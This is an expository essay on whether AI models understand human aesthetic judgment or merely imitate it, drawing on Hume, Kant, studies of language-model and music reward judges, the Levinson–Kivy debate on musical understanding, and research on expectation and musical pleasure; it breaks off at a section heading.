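# What would show that a model understands human aesthetic judgment and does not merely imitate it

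## What an aesthetic judgment is and how a model comes to make one

An aesthetic judgment is a claim about how good, beautiful, moving or well made a work is, and it is meant as more than a report of personal liking. Critics and prize juries make such judgments professionally, and everyone else makes them informally, for example after seeing a film. Developers now also have machine-learning models score songs, pictures and stories to compare generating systems, remove weak examples from a data set, or provide a training target for a new system. The scores often agree with people's, but it is harder to tell whether a model understands the standards people judge by or reaches the same answers another way. That question belongs as much to the philosophy of art and the psychology of music as to computer science.

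Suppose a critic ranks ten recordings of one piano sonata from best to worst, and a model given the same recordings returns the same order. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but it could have several other explanations. The model may respond to what the critic responds to, such as phrasing and control of tone. It may favour clean sound, which would produce the same order if the better pianists also had the better recording engineers. Or it may have recognised the performers and reproduced what reviewers wrote about them, in which case the sound played no part in the ranking.

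A language model can describe songs with some accuracy without hearing them. *MusicRec* (2026) had one rate songs on 58 musical attributes and compared the results with published ratings of 2,195 tracks. The overall rank correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.45. It was highest for lyrics, at 0.58, and lowest for rhythm and composition, both at 0.31, which is roughly what one would expect of a model working from titles and artists' names. These ratings described the songs rather than grading them, but anyone could also grade famous recordings without hearing them by relying on published reviews.

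### Liking and judging

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume described two common-sense views that seem to conflict. The first is that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so nobody can be mistaken about what pleases him. The second is that some judgments of taste are absurd. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would strike us as absurd, as if he had said a molehill was as high as Tenerife. The conflict eases once we distinguish liking a work, which is a fact about the person, from judging it, which is a claim about the work and can be wrong.

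For Hume, an aesthetic judgment is wrong when it departs from the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He explains these traits largely by what happens when one is missing. A critic without delicacy responds only to the more obvious qualities of a work. One without practice is confused and hesitant, and one who has never compared works admires frivolous beauties. A prejudiced critic is swayed by things that have nothing to do with the work, and one who lacks good sense cannot see how the parts serve the whole or the work's purpose.

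Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine that everyone supposes to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The kinsmen agreed with everybody that the wine was good, including anyone who had only heard that it was old and of a good vintage. They differed from the others in that their verdicts varied with what was in the barrel. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, but this would have been much harder to prove.

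Hume also asks of true judges, "How distinguish them from pretenders?", and answers that this is a question of fact, to be argued on evidence. The same question applies to the model with the ten recordings. His standard does not require a single ranking of everything. He finds no fault with a reader who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. How far competent judges agree has to be measured.

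In 1790, Immanuel Kant distinguished finding something pleasant from judging it beautiful. Someone who calls Canary wine pleasant speaks only for himself, but someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree. *The Demands of Beauty* (Williams, 2024) stresses Kant's strongly normative language, while *Universality Without Normativity* (Harbin, 2020) denies that the demand is normative at all. The more modest reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) is enough here. On that reading, someone who judges a thing beautiful claims to be correct, and whether the judgment is correct does not depend on what most people like. Some philosophers, citing questionnaires, doubt that ordinary people think this way. The encyclopedia replies that people who profess this doubt still treat some verdicts about music as better than others, and that their behavior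 is better evidence than their questionnaire answers.

If that is right, predicting the majority's choice is different from judging well, even when both give the same answer. Judging well means evaluating a work by the standard competent human judges use, which consists of the features they respond to and how those features make a work better or worse.

### How models arrive at a verdict

Models learn to judge from human verdicts, which are plentiful. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) interviewed the literary scholar Leif Weatherby about Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for taste. Weatherby points out that language models already incorporate "judgments of taste", from literary criticism to the ratings people give a model's replies.

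The simplest way to draw on that material is to ask a general language model to rate or compare works. A model used this way is called a language-model judge. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on 2,480 pairs of short stories from an online writing forum, counting the story with more upvotes as the one people preferred. Each judge wrote an explanation and then named a winner. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour the story in a particular position. The best judge tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the forum's readers on 73% of pairs. Small open models agreed on 56% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

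An audio-language model takes in sound as well as text and answers in text, so it can in principle listen to music. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked five open models to rate 2,748 clips of generated music from 1 to 5. They scored each clip by averaging the five digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a model putting 60% on "4" and 40% on "3" scores the clip 3.6. The scores for musical quality correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.11 to 0.31, while a single expert's ratings correlated with those of the other experts at 0.61. They add that even a high correlation would not show whether the model had responded to the music, to the written prompt that came with it or to the wording of the question.

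A reward model does not answer in words at all. It is a model trained on human comparisons to give a score, which developers then use to train another model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, built one for music from about 17,500 pairs of clips, most of them with a record of which clip a listener preferred. Existing networks, left unchanged, turn the sound and the prompt into lists of numbers, and a small new network turns those numbers into a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of works A and B, then

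P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that the listener prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 1.3 means nothing on its own. The formula also doesn't include the listener's reason for preferring A, so the network can use anything that helps predict the choice. Kim and colleagues' finished model picked the preferred clip in 70.9% of pairs it had not seen.

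Other scorers learn from ratings instead of choices. The data set *SongEval* (2025) holds 2,399 songs that 16 professional annotators rated on five qualities, including coherence and memorability. In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) held back 200 of these songs as a test. Two scorers trained on the rest reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 with the professionals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that was only asked for ratings, reached 0.52 to 0.61. On pairs of songs from generating systems outside the training set, the better of the two trained scorers picked the song listeners preferred 71% of the time. The measures differ, so the figures do not show the size of any drop, but close agreement on familiar material does not guarantee close agreement elsewhere.

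*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) likens tuning language models on thousands of raters' preferences to collecting the verdicts of Hume's true judges. The comparison is too generous to most of the data, because Hume thought true judges were rare, and much of the data comes from paid crowdworkers or anyone who clicked an upvote. The annotators behind *SongEval* are closer to what Hume had in mind. But even a perfect panel would provide only verdicts, and a model would still have to work out what they were about.

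### Imitation and understanding

A model can be wrong about what makes a work good and still predict people's verdicts well by relying on surface cues. A surface cue is a feature, such as length, fame or polish, that usually accompanies merit and correlates with good ratings but does not make a work good. Imitation here means producing the verdicts people give by relying on such cues. Understanding, as a working definition, means giving verdicts that depend on the features human standards depend on, even in new cases.

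Music has a clear case of the former. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, examined a widely used scorer trained on the *SongEval* ratings. Nearly half of its training songs were pop, with an average rating of 3.50 out of 5, while the 67 jazz songs averaged 2.44. The researchers trained a separate classifier to tell pop from everything else and ran both models on two collections of real recordings. The scorer's ratings and the classifier's measure of how pop-like each track was had a rank correlation of 0.88 in one collection and 0.81 in the other. Listeners' own taste for pop could explain some of this correlation, but the scorer chose pop over classical tracks 80.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% for listeners. Retraining the scorer to rely less on genre also raised its agreement with listeners, from 68.7% of pairs to 71.5%.

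The evidence from fiction is less clear. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a language-model judge chose the story by a "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem before it answers, in 59 of 60 pairs. Readers gave those stories about 55% of their votes. The readers hardly agreed among themselves, so their votes are a weak standard, but the judge's near-unanimity must still come from something the readers were not weighing. One candidate is sentence length, since the judge tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging.

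Neither definition mentions experience. On the traditional view, a judgment of beauty rests on felt pleasure or displeasure. People also judge on authority or by induction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats those judgments as derived from ones that someone based on feeling. On this account, a system that feels nothing could make only derived judgments. The working definition of understanding leaves open whether such a system could still understand aesthetic judgment, and whether, as some philosophers claim, no behaviour could ever show understanding.

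### Why agreement alone cannot tell them apart

Length is the best-documented surface cue in writing. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that the scores given by reward models for helpful answers rose strongly with length. Length is also easy to calculate with.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of texts, the better text is also the longer one 90% of the time. A judge who ignores quality and always picks the longer text is right 900 times. A judge who tracks quality and errs in one pair out of ten, whatever the lengths, is also right about 900 times. The two judges agree on about 820 pairs. Sorting the pairs by length shows the difference between them. In the 100 pairs where the better text is shorter, the first judge is always wrong, while the second is right about 90 times.

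| Pairs | Always picks the longer text | Tracks quality with 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, better text longer in 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Texts of equal length | 50% | 90% |
| Longer text is the worse one | 0% | 90% |

The first row is ordinary agreement with human verdicts, which cannot separate the two judges, even with another million pairs of the same mix. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about reward models that many different scoring functions fit the same human comparisons, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. To tell imitation from understanding, a test has to break the correlation between the cue and the quality.

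Real judges fall between the two columns. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied models that compare two answers to a question about a picture. The cue was how much detail an answer offered, and it misled in 32% of the pairs, where people had preferred the plainer answer. The stronger judges scored a little over 65% overall. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the cue misled in half of them, accuracy fell to around 55%. The published figures imply that OpenAI's GPT-4o was right in about 85% of the pairs where the more detailed answer was better, but in only about 26% of the others. Yet the same models often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, so they could identify what mattered in the picture but did not use it when judging.

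Another way to break the correlation is to hold quality constant and let the cue vary. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language-model judges in several languages, includes pairs of answers that human annotators called a tie. When a judge picked a winner anyway, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

Fein and colleagues controlled for length before testing on the forum stories. Readers preferred the longer story in 65% of the pairs, so a program that only counted words would have outscored the small open models. The researchers discarded pairs until the longer story was preferred only half the time, which lowers that program's score to 50%. This doesn't lower the score of a judge that relies on polish or a familiar genre, so those features would have to be balanced as well.

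## What a listener must be able to do to understand music

Balancing pairs of works for length or polish removes cues that should not count, but it doesn't establish which features should count or how a listener who grasps them would behave. Philosophers of music have long worked on that question with concert audiences in mind, and they disagree mainly about how much of a piece a listener has to grasp at once. Gracyk defines the two positions in a review of *Musical Concerns*. Concatenationism is the view that moment-to-moment listening matters most in appreciating music. Architectonicism is the view that many works also call for conscious awareness of their large-scale form, meaning the plan by which themes appear, change key and return.

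### Following music from part to part

The English writer Edmund Gurney argued in *The Power of Sound* (1880) that people listen to music part by part. We can take in a great building with a sweep of the eye, but in music "the attention is focussed on each part as it comes". Gurney thought this was true of every listener, expert or not, so he concluded that pleasure in a whole movement is only "the sum of our enjoyments from moment to moment". The book attracted little attention, and twentieth-century theorists mostly explained works from the top down, as large designs.

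The philosopher Jerrold Levinson revived Gurney's idea in *Music in the Moment* (1997). His view consists of four propositions, which the music theorist Justin London quotes in his review of the book (1999). The first is that understanding music is mainly a matter of hearing individual bits and the immediate progressions between them. The second is that enjoyment comes only from the successive parts, never from the whole as such or from relations between distant parts. The third is that form is mainly a matter of how convincingly each part follows the last. The fourth is that the value of a piece depends entirely on how impressive its parts are and how convincingly they follow one another.

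Levinson's propositions differ in strength. In those about understanding and form, he writes "centrally", which allows other factors a smaller part. Those about enjoyment and value are stronger, using "only" and "wholly". The claim about value bears most directly on aesthetic judgment, since it implies that a critic could judge a symphony's worth correctly without thinking about its overall plan.

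To hear a melody, a listener must still keep each note in mind when the next one sounds. Levinson explains this through quasi-hearing, which he describes as "seeming to hear a span of music" while strictly hearing just one element of it. The span includes the notes just past and those about to come, and Renero (2009), in *Experience and Consciousness*, stresses that on Levinson's account this happens without conscious effort. Psychologists have a related notion, the perceptual present, which is the longest stretch of time that people take in as a unit. *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception* (Tillmann and Bigand, 2004) cites estimates of five to ten seconds for it.

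Levinson calls the ability he has in mind basic musical understanding. He doesn't define it exactly, but he lists seven marks of it:

- absorption in the present moment of the music
- active following of its progress
- inward seconding of its movement, which is roughly going along with the music as if moving with it
- sensitivity to alteration
- the ability to reproduce music
- the ability to continue it
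- a grasp of the emotion it expresses

By "basic" he means that all other musical understanding depends on it, not that it is elementary.

Renero's example is the four-note figure that opens Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. On Levinson's view, a listener should be able to hum the figure afterwards, recognise it as Beethoven transforms it, and hear the drama in it. The listener needn't know that it supplies the first theme of a movement in sonata form, or that it leads into the second theme and then sounds quietly beneath it. Levinson allows that a good description of a piece is evidence that someone has heard it in the right way, but he thinks it is neither necessary nor sufficient. This makes language models awkward to test, because they produce descriptions more readily than anything else and can describe songs they have never heard.

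Levinson's main argument is that knowing the large-scale form of a piece does little to change how it sounds during listening. London illustrates this with the golden section, a proportion that some analysts look for in music. A listener who has to be told that a piece consists entirely of golden-section proportions evidently didn't hear them, and knowing about them doesn't make the piece sound better. Levinson also had a practical motive. He thought many people capable of loving classical music had stayed away because they believed they first had to master its forms.

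### The case for large-scale form

The philosopher Peter Kivy replied to Levinson in 2001, admitting that his objections were emotional as well as intellectual. Tozawa's *Music is a Chain or a Hierarchy of Events?* follows the exchange point by point. Kivy argued partly from his own experience. Between the ages of twelve and seventeen, his way of listening changed so that he heard more of both the overall design and the local detail, and his enjoyment grew enormously. If Levinson was right, Kivy had misunderstood this change.

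Kivy's argument starts from a listener who hears a theme return, connects it with a passage from several minutes earlier, and knows what the return means at that point in the form. Kivy thought this gave a deep musical satisfaction and took practice and explicit knowledge. He compared listening to a game of hide and seek, in which the composer disguises a theme and the listener has to find it. Levinson had used a Schoenberg string quartet as an example of music that a listener might fail to "get". Kivy answered with the finale of Mahler's Ninth Symphony, which is written in the familiar system of keys. Following the music from moment to moment seems not to be enough there. A listener who is lost in the finale lacks "the big picture", he said, because she doesn't know where anything belongs.

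Kivy accepted that basic musical understanding was necessary but denied that it was sufficient, at least for most Western classical music. He compared it to the foundation of a house: "You can't live in the foundation." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* (2007), he regarded awareness of form as perception informed by sophisticated concepts, not as something the intellect adds to hearing, so someone who knows what a recapitulation is can hear one begin.

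Levinson replied that Kivy had assumed what he needed to prove about Mahler. The finale might succeed because each moment leads convincingly to the next, and a listener's trouble with it might come from not following those connections. Kivy had also confused the general ability to understand music of a certain kind with understanding one particular work. A person can have the ability and still not follow the Mahler, which may need more hearings. On expression, Levinson thought Kivy had the priorities backwards. Someone who heard only patterns and structure, and never heard music as the utterance of a feeling, would have missed most of what makes it important to us.

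Levinson made some concessions, most of them already in the book. In what he calls qualified concatenationism, he allows that awareness of large-scale form might make individual passages more impressive, make the transitions between them more convincing, make quasi-hearing easier, reveal further aesthetic qualities, and provide a separate, intellectual pleasure. He judged the total contribution of these five effects to be small for most Western music. Huovinen (2013), in *Concatenationism and Anti-Architectonicism in Musical Understanding*, concludes that with these qualifications Levinson had himself accepted a modest architectonicism.

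So the two sides agree that both kinds of listening exist and contribute something, but they disagree about how much each matters. Introspection is a poor way to settle this, because Levinson and Kivy introspected and got different answers. In a 1999 symposium on the book, which Tozawa also reports, Bruno Repp suggested that the processes behind moment-to-moment listening may be hierarchical and largely unconscious, and that a listener builds a mental picture of a work's form gradually, over many hearings. If so, form could influence listeners who are unaware of it, and asking them about it after one hearing would miss the effect.

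### What each side predicts when the order changes

The two positions imply different things about how a piece will sound when it is rearranged. Suppose a three-minute piece has four sections of 45 seconds, and the two middle ones are swapped. All three joins between sections are now new, but each section is unchanged inside. If a listener quasi-hears about ten seconds back, only the ten seconds after each join will sound different, or 30 seconds in total. A strict concatenationist should therefore expect the damage to be confined to about a sixth of the piece, and to disappear if an editor smooths the joins. On this view, cutting the piece into six-second chunks and shuffling them would do much more damage, because nearly every ten-second span would contain a false join and the listener would rarely hear one thing lead properly to another.

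An architectonicist, who thinks understanding music requires grasping its large-scale form, should expect swapping a piece's sections to damage it even if the transitions are smooth. A theme that comes back before the composer has developed it no longer works as a return. Listeners who know the form should notice the damage most. Levinson's qualified view implies a small loss in most works and a larger one in the exceptional pieces where he admits that form matters.

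The experiments that Tillmann and Bigand review mostly favour Levinson over Kivy. In one, however, reversing the order of six-second chunks left ratings of coherence unchanged, which is hard for both to explain. So if a model's score stays the same when sections are swapped, that isn't by itself a failure. The result has to be compared with how trained and untrained people respond to the same two versions.

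### Knowing that a piece is ending

London's strongest objection concerns endings. Levinson argued that the return of an opening phrase at the close satisfies listeners because it sounds familiar and then somehow fitting, without their having to think of the beginning. London replies that to hear the return as fitting, a listener must already have some awareness of its part in closing the piece. More generally, anyone with even a basic understanding of a piece would know whether it had ended or was about to end, and London sees hardly any room for that knowledge in Levinson's account.

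A concatenationist can answer part of this. Composers mark endings with cadences, short chord formulas that bring a phrase to rest, and a cadence fits within the span of quasi-hearing. But a cadence can close a phrase, a section or the whole work, and which one it closes can depend on what came long before. A test of this ability should therefore include false endings, where the local signals suggest that the music is over but the larger plan is incomplete.

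According to Renero, the philosopher Stephen Davies holds that a listener who understands music can recognise endings, tell when a performance has broken off, recognise a theme even when its repetition is inexact, and hear tension rise and fall. The listener can also predict how the music will go on, and tell a surprising but appropriate continuation from a performer's mistake. This last ability is more demanding than prediction, because the surprise and the mistake may be equally improbable, and a listener who registers only improbability could not then tell them apart.

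### The concepts a trained listener hears with

The philosopher Mark DeBellis approaches the subject through ear training, in which music students learn to identify what they hear. His paper *Conceptual and Nonconceptual Modes of Music Perception* (2005) starts from evidence that ordinary listeners unconsciously encode a melody as positions in a scale. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", for example, begins 1, 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 5. He then imagines Karl, a student taking down a melody in an exam, who isn't sure whether the note he just heard was the fourth or the fifth of the scale. If the evidence is right, Karl has already unconsciously encoded the note as the fifth. But he doubts that it is the fifth, and a rational person doesn't believe and doubt the same thing at once, so the encoding cannot be a belief that the note is the fifth.

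DeBellis argues that Karl lacks any concept of the fifth, not just the theorist's. To have a concept of yellow from seeing, a person must be able to sort yellow things from the rest and recognise a later one as the same colour. Ordinary listeners can't do this with the notes of a scale. They can't pick out all the fifths in a melody or reliably tell when one comes up again. If they could, ear training would only teach them names for notes they already recognised, and it would be as easy as learning to type. They do have concepts of familiar tunes and of styles, and can easily tell a polka from reggae.

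Training at least partly connects hearing to theory, so an expert hears a note as the fifth and knows that it is the fifth. DeBellis doesn't think the two ever merge completely, because professional analysts still discover structures in works they have known for years.

Karl is useful for thinking about models because he knows things about music that he cannot hear. A model could be a more extreme case, able to explain scale degrees perfectly in text but unable to find one in a recording. DeBellis's criterion is also easy to apply. A listener has the concept if they can sort and recognise instances of it, whether or not they can define it.

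It is less clear that understanding requires such concepts. Malcolm Budd, another philosopher of music, holds that a listener can perceive phrases, cadences and progressions without conceiving of them in a theorist's terms. In his earlier work DeBellis argued that hearing even fairly basic features, such as the different kinds of cadence, means applying concepts like "dominant seventh" while listening. Davies replied that a serious listener could develop those concepts without lessons. Huovinen then offered a hard case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a melody in C major returns in D-flat major, in a lower octave. One listener hears it as higher because D-flat is a half-step above C, while another hears it as lower because every note is lower. The melody has moved down by a major seventh, and only someone who sees why both listeners have a point fully understands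 the change. People usually need lessons to learn to hear this.

The case shows that training can matter to a full account of a passage. But for basic understanding, Levinson requires only that a listener follow the tune, and the case doesn't show that either listener failed to do that.

### Background knowledge

Levinson expects listeners to have absorbed a good deal of other music, especially the music a composer was building on, and to hear a piece several times before they properly understand it. London thinks this requirement fits poorly with Levinson's emphasis on the moment, and he uses one of Levinson's own earlier examples, in which Richard Strauss composes a work in 1897 that sounds identical to Schoenberg's *Pierrot Lunaire* of 1912. Levinson held that Strauss's work would be stranger, more anguished and more eerie than Schoenberg's, because listeners would set it against an earlier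 tradition. We hear eeriness in the moment, but if how eerie a work is depends on when it was composed, hearing it correctly takes knowledge that listeners can't get from the sound alone.

Gracyk makes the same point with the critic Theodor Adorno's example of a man in the subway whistling a tune from Brahms's First Symphony. Levinson defended the man, but Gracyk objects that the tune means more within the symphony, where Brahms was answering both Beethoven and the claim that the symphony was dead as a form, and that the whistler cares about none of this.

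In a blind test, hiding the composer's name stops a judge from relying on the composer's reputation, but it may also hide the date and tradition that a competent critic would use. One remedy is to tell the judge the period and style but not the name.

### Hearing movement

Hearing movement in music is a more basic requirement than any of these. A loud chord may frighten a dog, but the dog presumably doesn't hear a melody climb, wander and come to rest. Roger Scruton argued that hearing sounds as tones in this way is irreducibly metaphorical, since it applies ideas of space and motion to something that has neither. Budd objected that nobody had explained what a metaphorical experience would be, and suggested that purely musical terms could replace the spatial ones. Davies thinks we need the spatial terms but that they are literal, in the secondary sense in which a stock market goes up and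 down. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Music, aesthetics of* (1998), Levinson suggests as a compromise that we hear music as moving although nothing in it moves in the way we hear.

All of them agree that a listener hears relations between notes and not just a series of frequencies. A person who hears these relations will therefore recognise a tune when a singer starts it on a different note, even if no frequency stays the same. The rest of the dispute is about what the experience is like or how to describe it, and someone who hears by metaphor would recognise the tune just as well as someone who doesn't.

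### Understanding a piece and valuing it

Levinson explains understanding by how well a listener hears each part of the music lead to the next, and value by how well the parts lead to one another. Huovinen objects that this ties understanding and value too closely, making it difficult to see how anyone could understand music without valuing it, or value it without understanding it. Yet both seem to happen often. A critic may find a concerto dull because they follow every turn of it, and many people love pieces that bewilder them.

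Anyone testing a judge needs to distinguish understanding music from judging how good it is. A judge could notice changes and predict continuations, which show a grasp of how a piece goes, and still have no idea what makes one piece better than another. Nor does a low rating show that the judge failed to understand the piece. The seven marks describe an understanding that good musical judgment probably requires, but a test of judgment must also check whether the verdicts change with the features that the other tests show the judge can hear.

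Renero tries to reconcile the two camps by treating understanding as several things, including grasping music by following it and analysing or explaining it, so the camps need not compete. Levinson replied in private correspondence that everyone already accepts these different kinds of understanding, and that the dispute is over how important each is and how far each depends on the others. Levinson seems right, and Renero's distinctions do not resolve that dispute.

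Renero's other proposal, which is more useful here, is that understanding comes in levels, which depend on a listener's abilities, and in degrees, which depend on the time spent listening. A listener who can tell the violas from the clarinet in Smetana's overture to *The Bartered Bride* follows the theme as it passes between them better than one who can barely distinguish the instruments. Someone who listens attentively to Bruckner's Eighth Symphony twice a week for a year will hear more in it than someone who hears it twice. Renero concedes that nobody knows how to measure such degrees exactly. Still, the proposal is a reason to report a model's separate abilities instead of a single verdict on whether it understands music.

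### Which requirements a test can reach

Behaviour reveals some of these requirements more fully than others. An observer can check some by watching what the listener does, but must infer others from a pattern of responses. A few concern what the listener experiences.

| Requirement | Who proposes it | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to alteration | Levinson | Direct: picks out the changed version |
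| Reproducing a passage | Levinson; Kivy thinks it unnecessary | Direct: hums the passage or recognises it later |
| Continuing a passage | Levinson, Davies | Direct: supplies a fitting next phrase, tells a surprise from a blunder |
| Recognising an ending | London, Davies | Direct: tells a finished piece from one that breaks off |
| Hearing with concepts | DeBellis | Direct: sorts notes or cadences by type |
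| Grasp of large-scale form | Kivy | Direct: places a passage in the whole, notices reordered sections |
| Active following | Levinson | Indirect: responses change at the right moments |
| Grasp of expression | Levinson | Indirect: judgments of feeling track changes in the music |
| Hearing movement | Scruton | Partly direct: recognises a tune at a new pitch; the rest is experience |
| Absorption in the present | Levinson | Experience |
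| Inward seconding | Levinson | Experience |

We can test only indirectly whether a listener follows a piece of music, because no single act amounts to following. A listener who notices an altered note, expects the cadence and is puzzled when it doesn't arrive has very probably been following, but each response alone has other explanations. Tests of whether a listener grasps expression are also indirect, because someone can call a slow piece in a minor key "sad" just by noticing that it is slow and minor. Better evidence would come from music where tempo and key are misleading, or where the feeling changes while they stay the same.

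People can show absorption and inward seconding by keeping still or tapping a foot, but they can also fake these signs or have the feelings without showing them. Some philosophers hold that understanding music requires feeling. If they are right, a listener needs both absorption and inward seconding to understand music, and no list of tasks will test for them.

Even the requirements that can be observed directly need careful tests, because a task can be easier than the ability it is meant to measure. A tape recorder can reproduce any passage without understanding it, and many people who understand music well can't carry a tune. Levinson replied to Kivy on this point that he had never meant humming alone, and that recognising a passage and keeping up with it also counted. Recognition is also a better test, provided the theme returns altered, in a new key or on a different instrument, so that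 a stored copy of the sound is not enough.

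## Testing whether judgments of music follow expectation and surprise

A listener who can continue a phrase that breaks off, as Levinson and Davies require, must have some idea of what is likely to come next. Many psychologists think these expectations also explain much of the pleasure people take in music. If they are right, people's ratings of music should depend on how expected the notes are, and so should the ratings of a model that responds to music as people do.

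The theory goes back to Leonard Meyer's *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956). Meyer, an American music theorist, argued that music moves people by setting up expectations and then meeting, delaying or breaking them. Someone who has just heard "do, re, mi, fa, sol, la, ti" expects the final "do". A composer can supply it, hold it back for a few bars, or write a different note. Meyer thought some expectations come from general habits of perception and others from years of hearing music in a particular style.

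Eugene Narmour tried to make the theory specific enough to be proved wrong. Under one of his rules, listeners expect a small step in pitch to be followed by another in the same direction, and a large leap to be followed by a change of direction. David Huron, in *Sweet Anticipation* (2006), divided a listener's response into five parts: imagining what may come, growing tense as it approaches, a small reward for having predicted correctly, a fast reflex, and a slower appraisal. Because the reflex and the appraisal are separate, a chord can startle someone who enjoys it a moment later.

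Huron also distinguished expectations by their source, as Korkor, Noreika and colleagues (2025) explain in *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening*. People expect what is usual in the style, what they remember of the particular piece, and what the last few seconds suggest. These expectations can conflict, and the experiments the paper cites generally find that expectations about style override memory of the piece. This would explain why an odd chord can still sound odd to someone who knows it is coming.

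### Putting numbers on expectation

Most recent experiments measure expectation with IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music), a computer model developed by the psychologist Marcus Pearce. It counts how often each note followed the previous one, the previous two, and so on in a collection of melodies, then combines the counts into a probability for every possible next note. It also keeps separate counts for the current piece, so it gives a higher probability to patterns that have already occurred there. IDyOM is usually trained on only 566 German folk songs, 152 Canadian folk songs and 185 chorale melodies harmonised by Bach, yet it has accounted for up to 83% of the variance in Western listeners' expectations about pitch.

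Two quantities follow from the probabilities. Surprise describes the note that arrives, and uncertainty describes the listener's state just before it does:

surprise = −log₂ p(note given context)

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next notes

Surprise and uncertainty are both measured in bits. A note with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Uncertainty is the average surprise across all possible next notes, weighted by their probabilities.

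Suppose a phrase can continue in three ways, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.16 bits. In another phrase, eight notes are equally likely.

| Context | Uncertainty | Surprise of the note that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Three notes, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.16 bits | 0.51, 2.32 or 3.32 bits |
| Eight notes, at 0.125 each | 3 bits | 3 bits, whichever it is |

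The rarest note in the first phrase is about as surprising as any note in the second. But a listener to the first phrase was fairly confident of hearing something else, and the note was 2.2 bits more surprising than the average they should have expected. A listener to the second phrase had no reason to expect one note over another, so no note could confirm or upset their expectation. A theory based only on surprise would barely distinguish between the two moments.

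### What listeners prefer

Vincent Cheung and colleagues tested both quantities together in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019). They took 30 chord progressions from songs in the US Billboard charts, removed the melodies and lyrics, moved everything into C major, and played each chord for 2.4 seconds. While listening, 39 adults moved a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord. According to the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song*, listeners enjoyed a surprising chord when they were sure what was coming and an unsurprising one when they were unsure.

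One explanation is that pleasure rewards learning. A confident listener who is wrong has found something to learn, and an unsure listener who guesses right learns that the guess was good. A surprise teaches a confused listener little, because they can't tell what to change.

The size of the effect is easier to see in a later analysis of the same ratings. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, expressed surprise, uncertainty and pleasantness in standard deviations from their averages. With other measured features held at their averages, their estimates come to roughly

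pleasantness = −0.32 × surprise − 0.14 × uncertainty − 0.12 × surprise × uncertainty.

The last term is the interaction, meaning the extent to which the effect of surprise depends on uncertainty. Putting in values one standard deviation above and below average gives four cases:

| Listener's state | Expected chord | Surprising chord |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | +0.34 | −0.06 |
| Uncertain | +0.30 | −0.58 |

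Surprise lowers pleasantness in both rows, but by more than twice as much when the listener is uncertain. Even confident listeners find the surprising chord less pleasant here, so this result is weaker than the usual summary that they prefer it. However, the equation fits straight lines to the data, and very surprising chords were rare in these songs, so it could miss a liking for the occasional large surprise.

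*Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019) found something similar with melodies. Gold, Pearce and colleagues had 43 people rate 55 unaccompanied melodies from real pieces, each about 30 seconds long and played on a synthesised flute. They excluded the 18% of trials in which a listener recognised the tune. People most liked melodies with intermediate levels of both surprise and uncertainty, and they preferred more predictable notes in more uncertain melodies. A second group of 27 people heard the melodies seven times. Their liking fell with repetition, but they still preferred the intermediate melodies.

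In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (2023), Gold, Pearce and colleagues repeated their experiment with 24 new listeners in a brain scanner, who rated their liking with a joystick on a scale from −150 to 150 as they listened. Liking fell by about 12 points for each standard deviation of surprise, with no sign of a peak at intermediate surprise. Surprise and uncertainty interacted again. Listeners most liked high-uncertainty melodies with little surprise and low-uncertainty melodies with an intermediate amount. The abstract calls the latter amount "high", but the detailed results don't support that. An equation that included surprise and each listener's general liking for the melodies explained 46.2% of the variance in liking. Adding uncertainty and the interaction raised this to 49.6%, so the interaction is a real but small part of what people enjoy.

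### Expectations that need no knowledge of music

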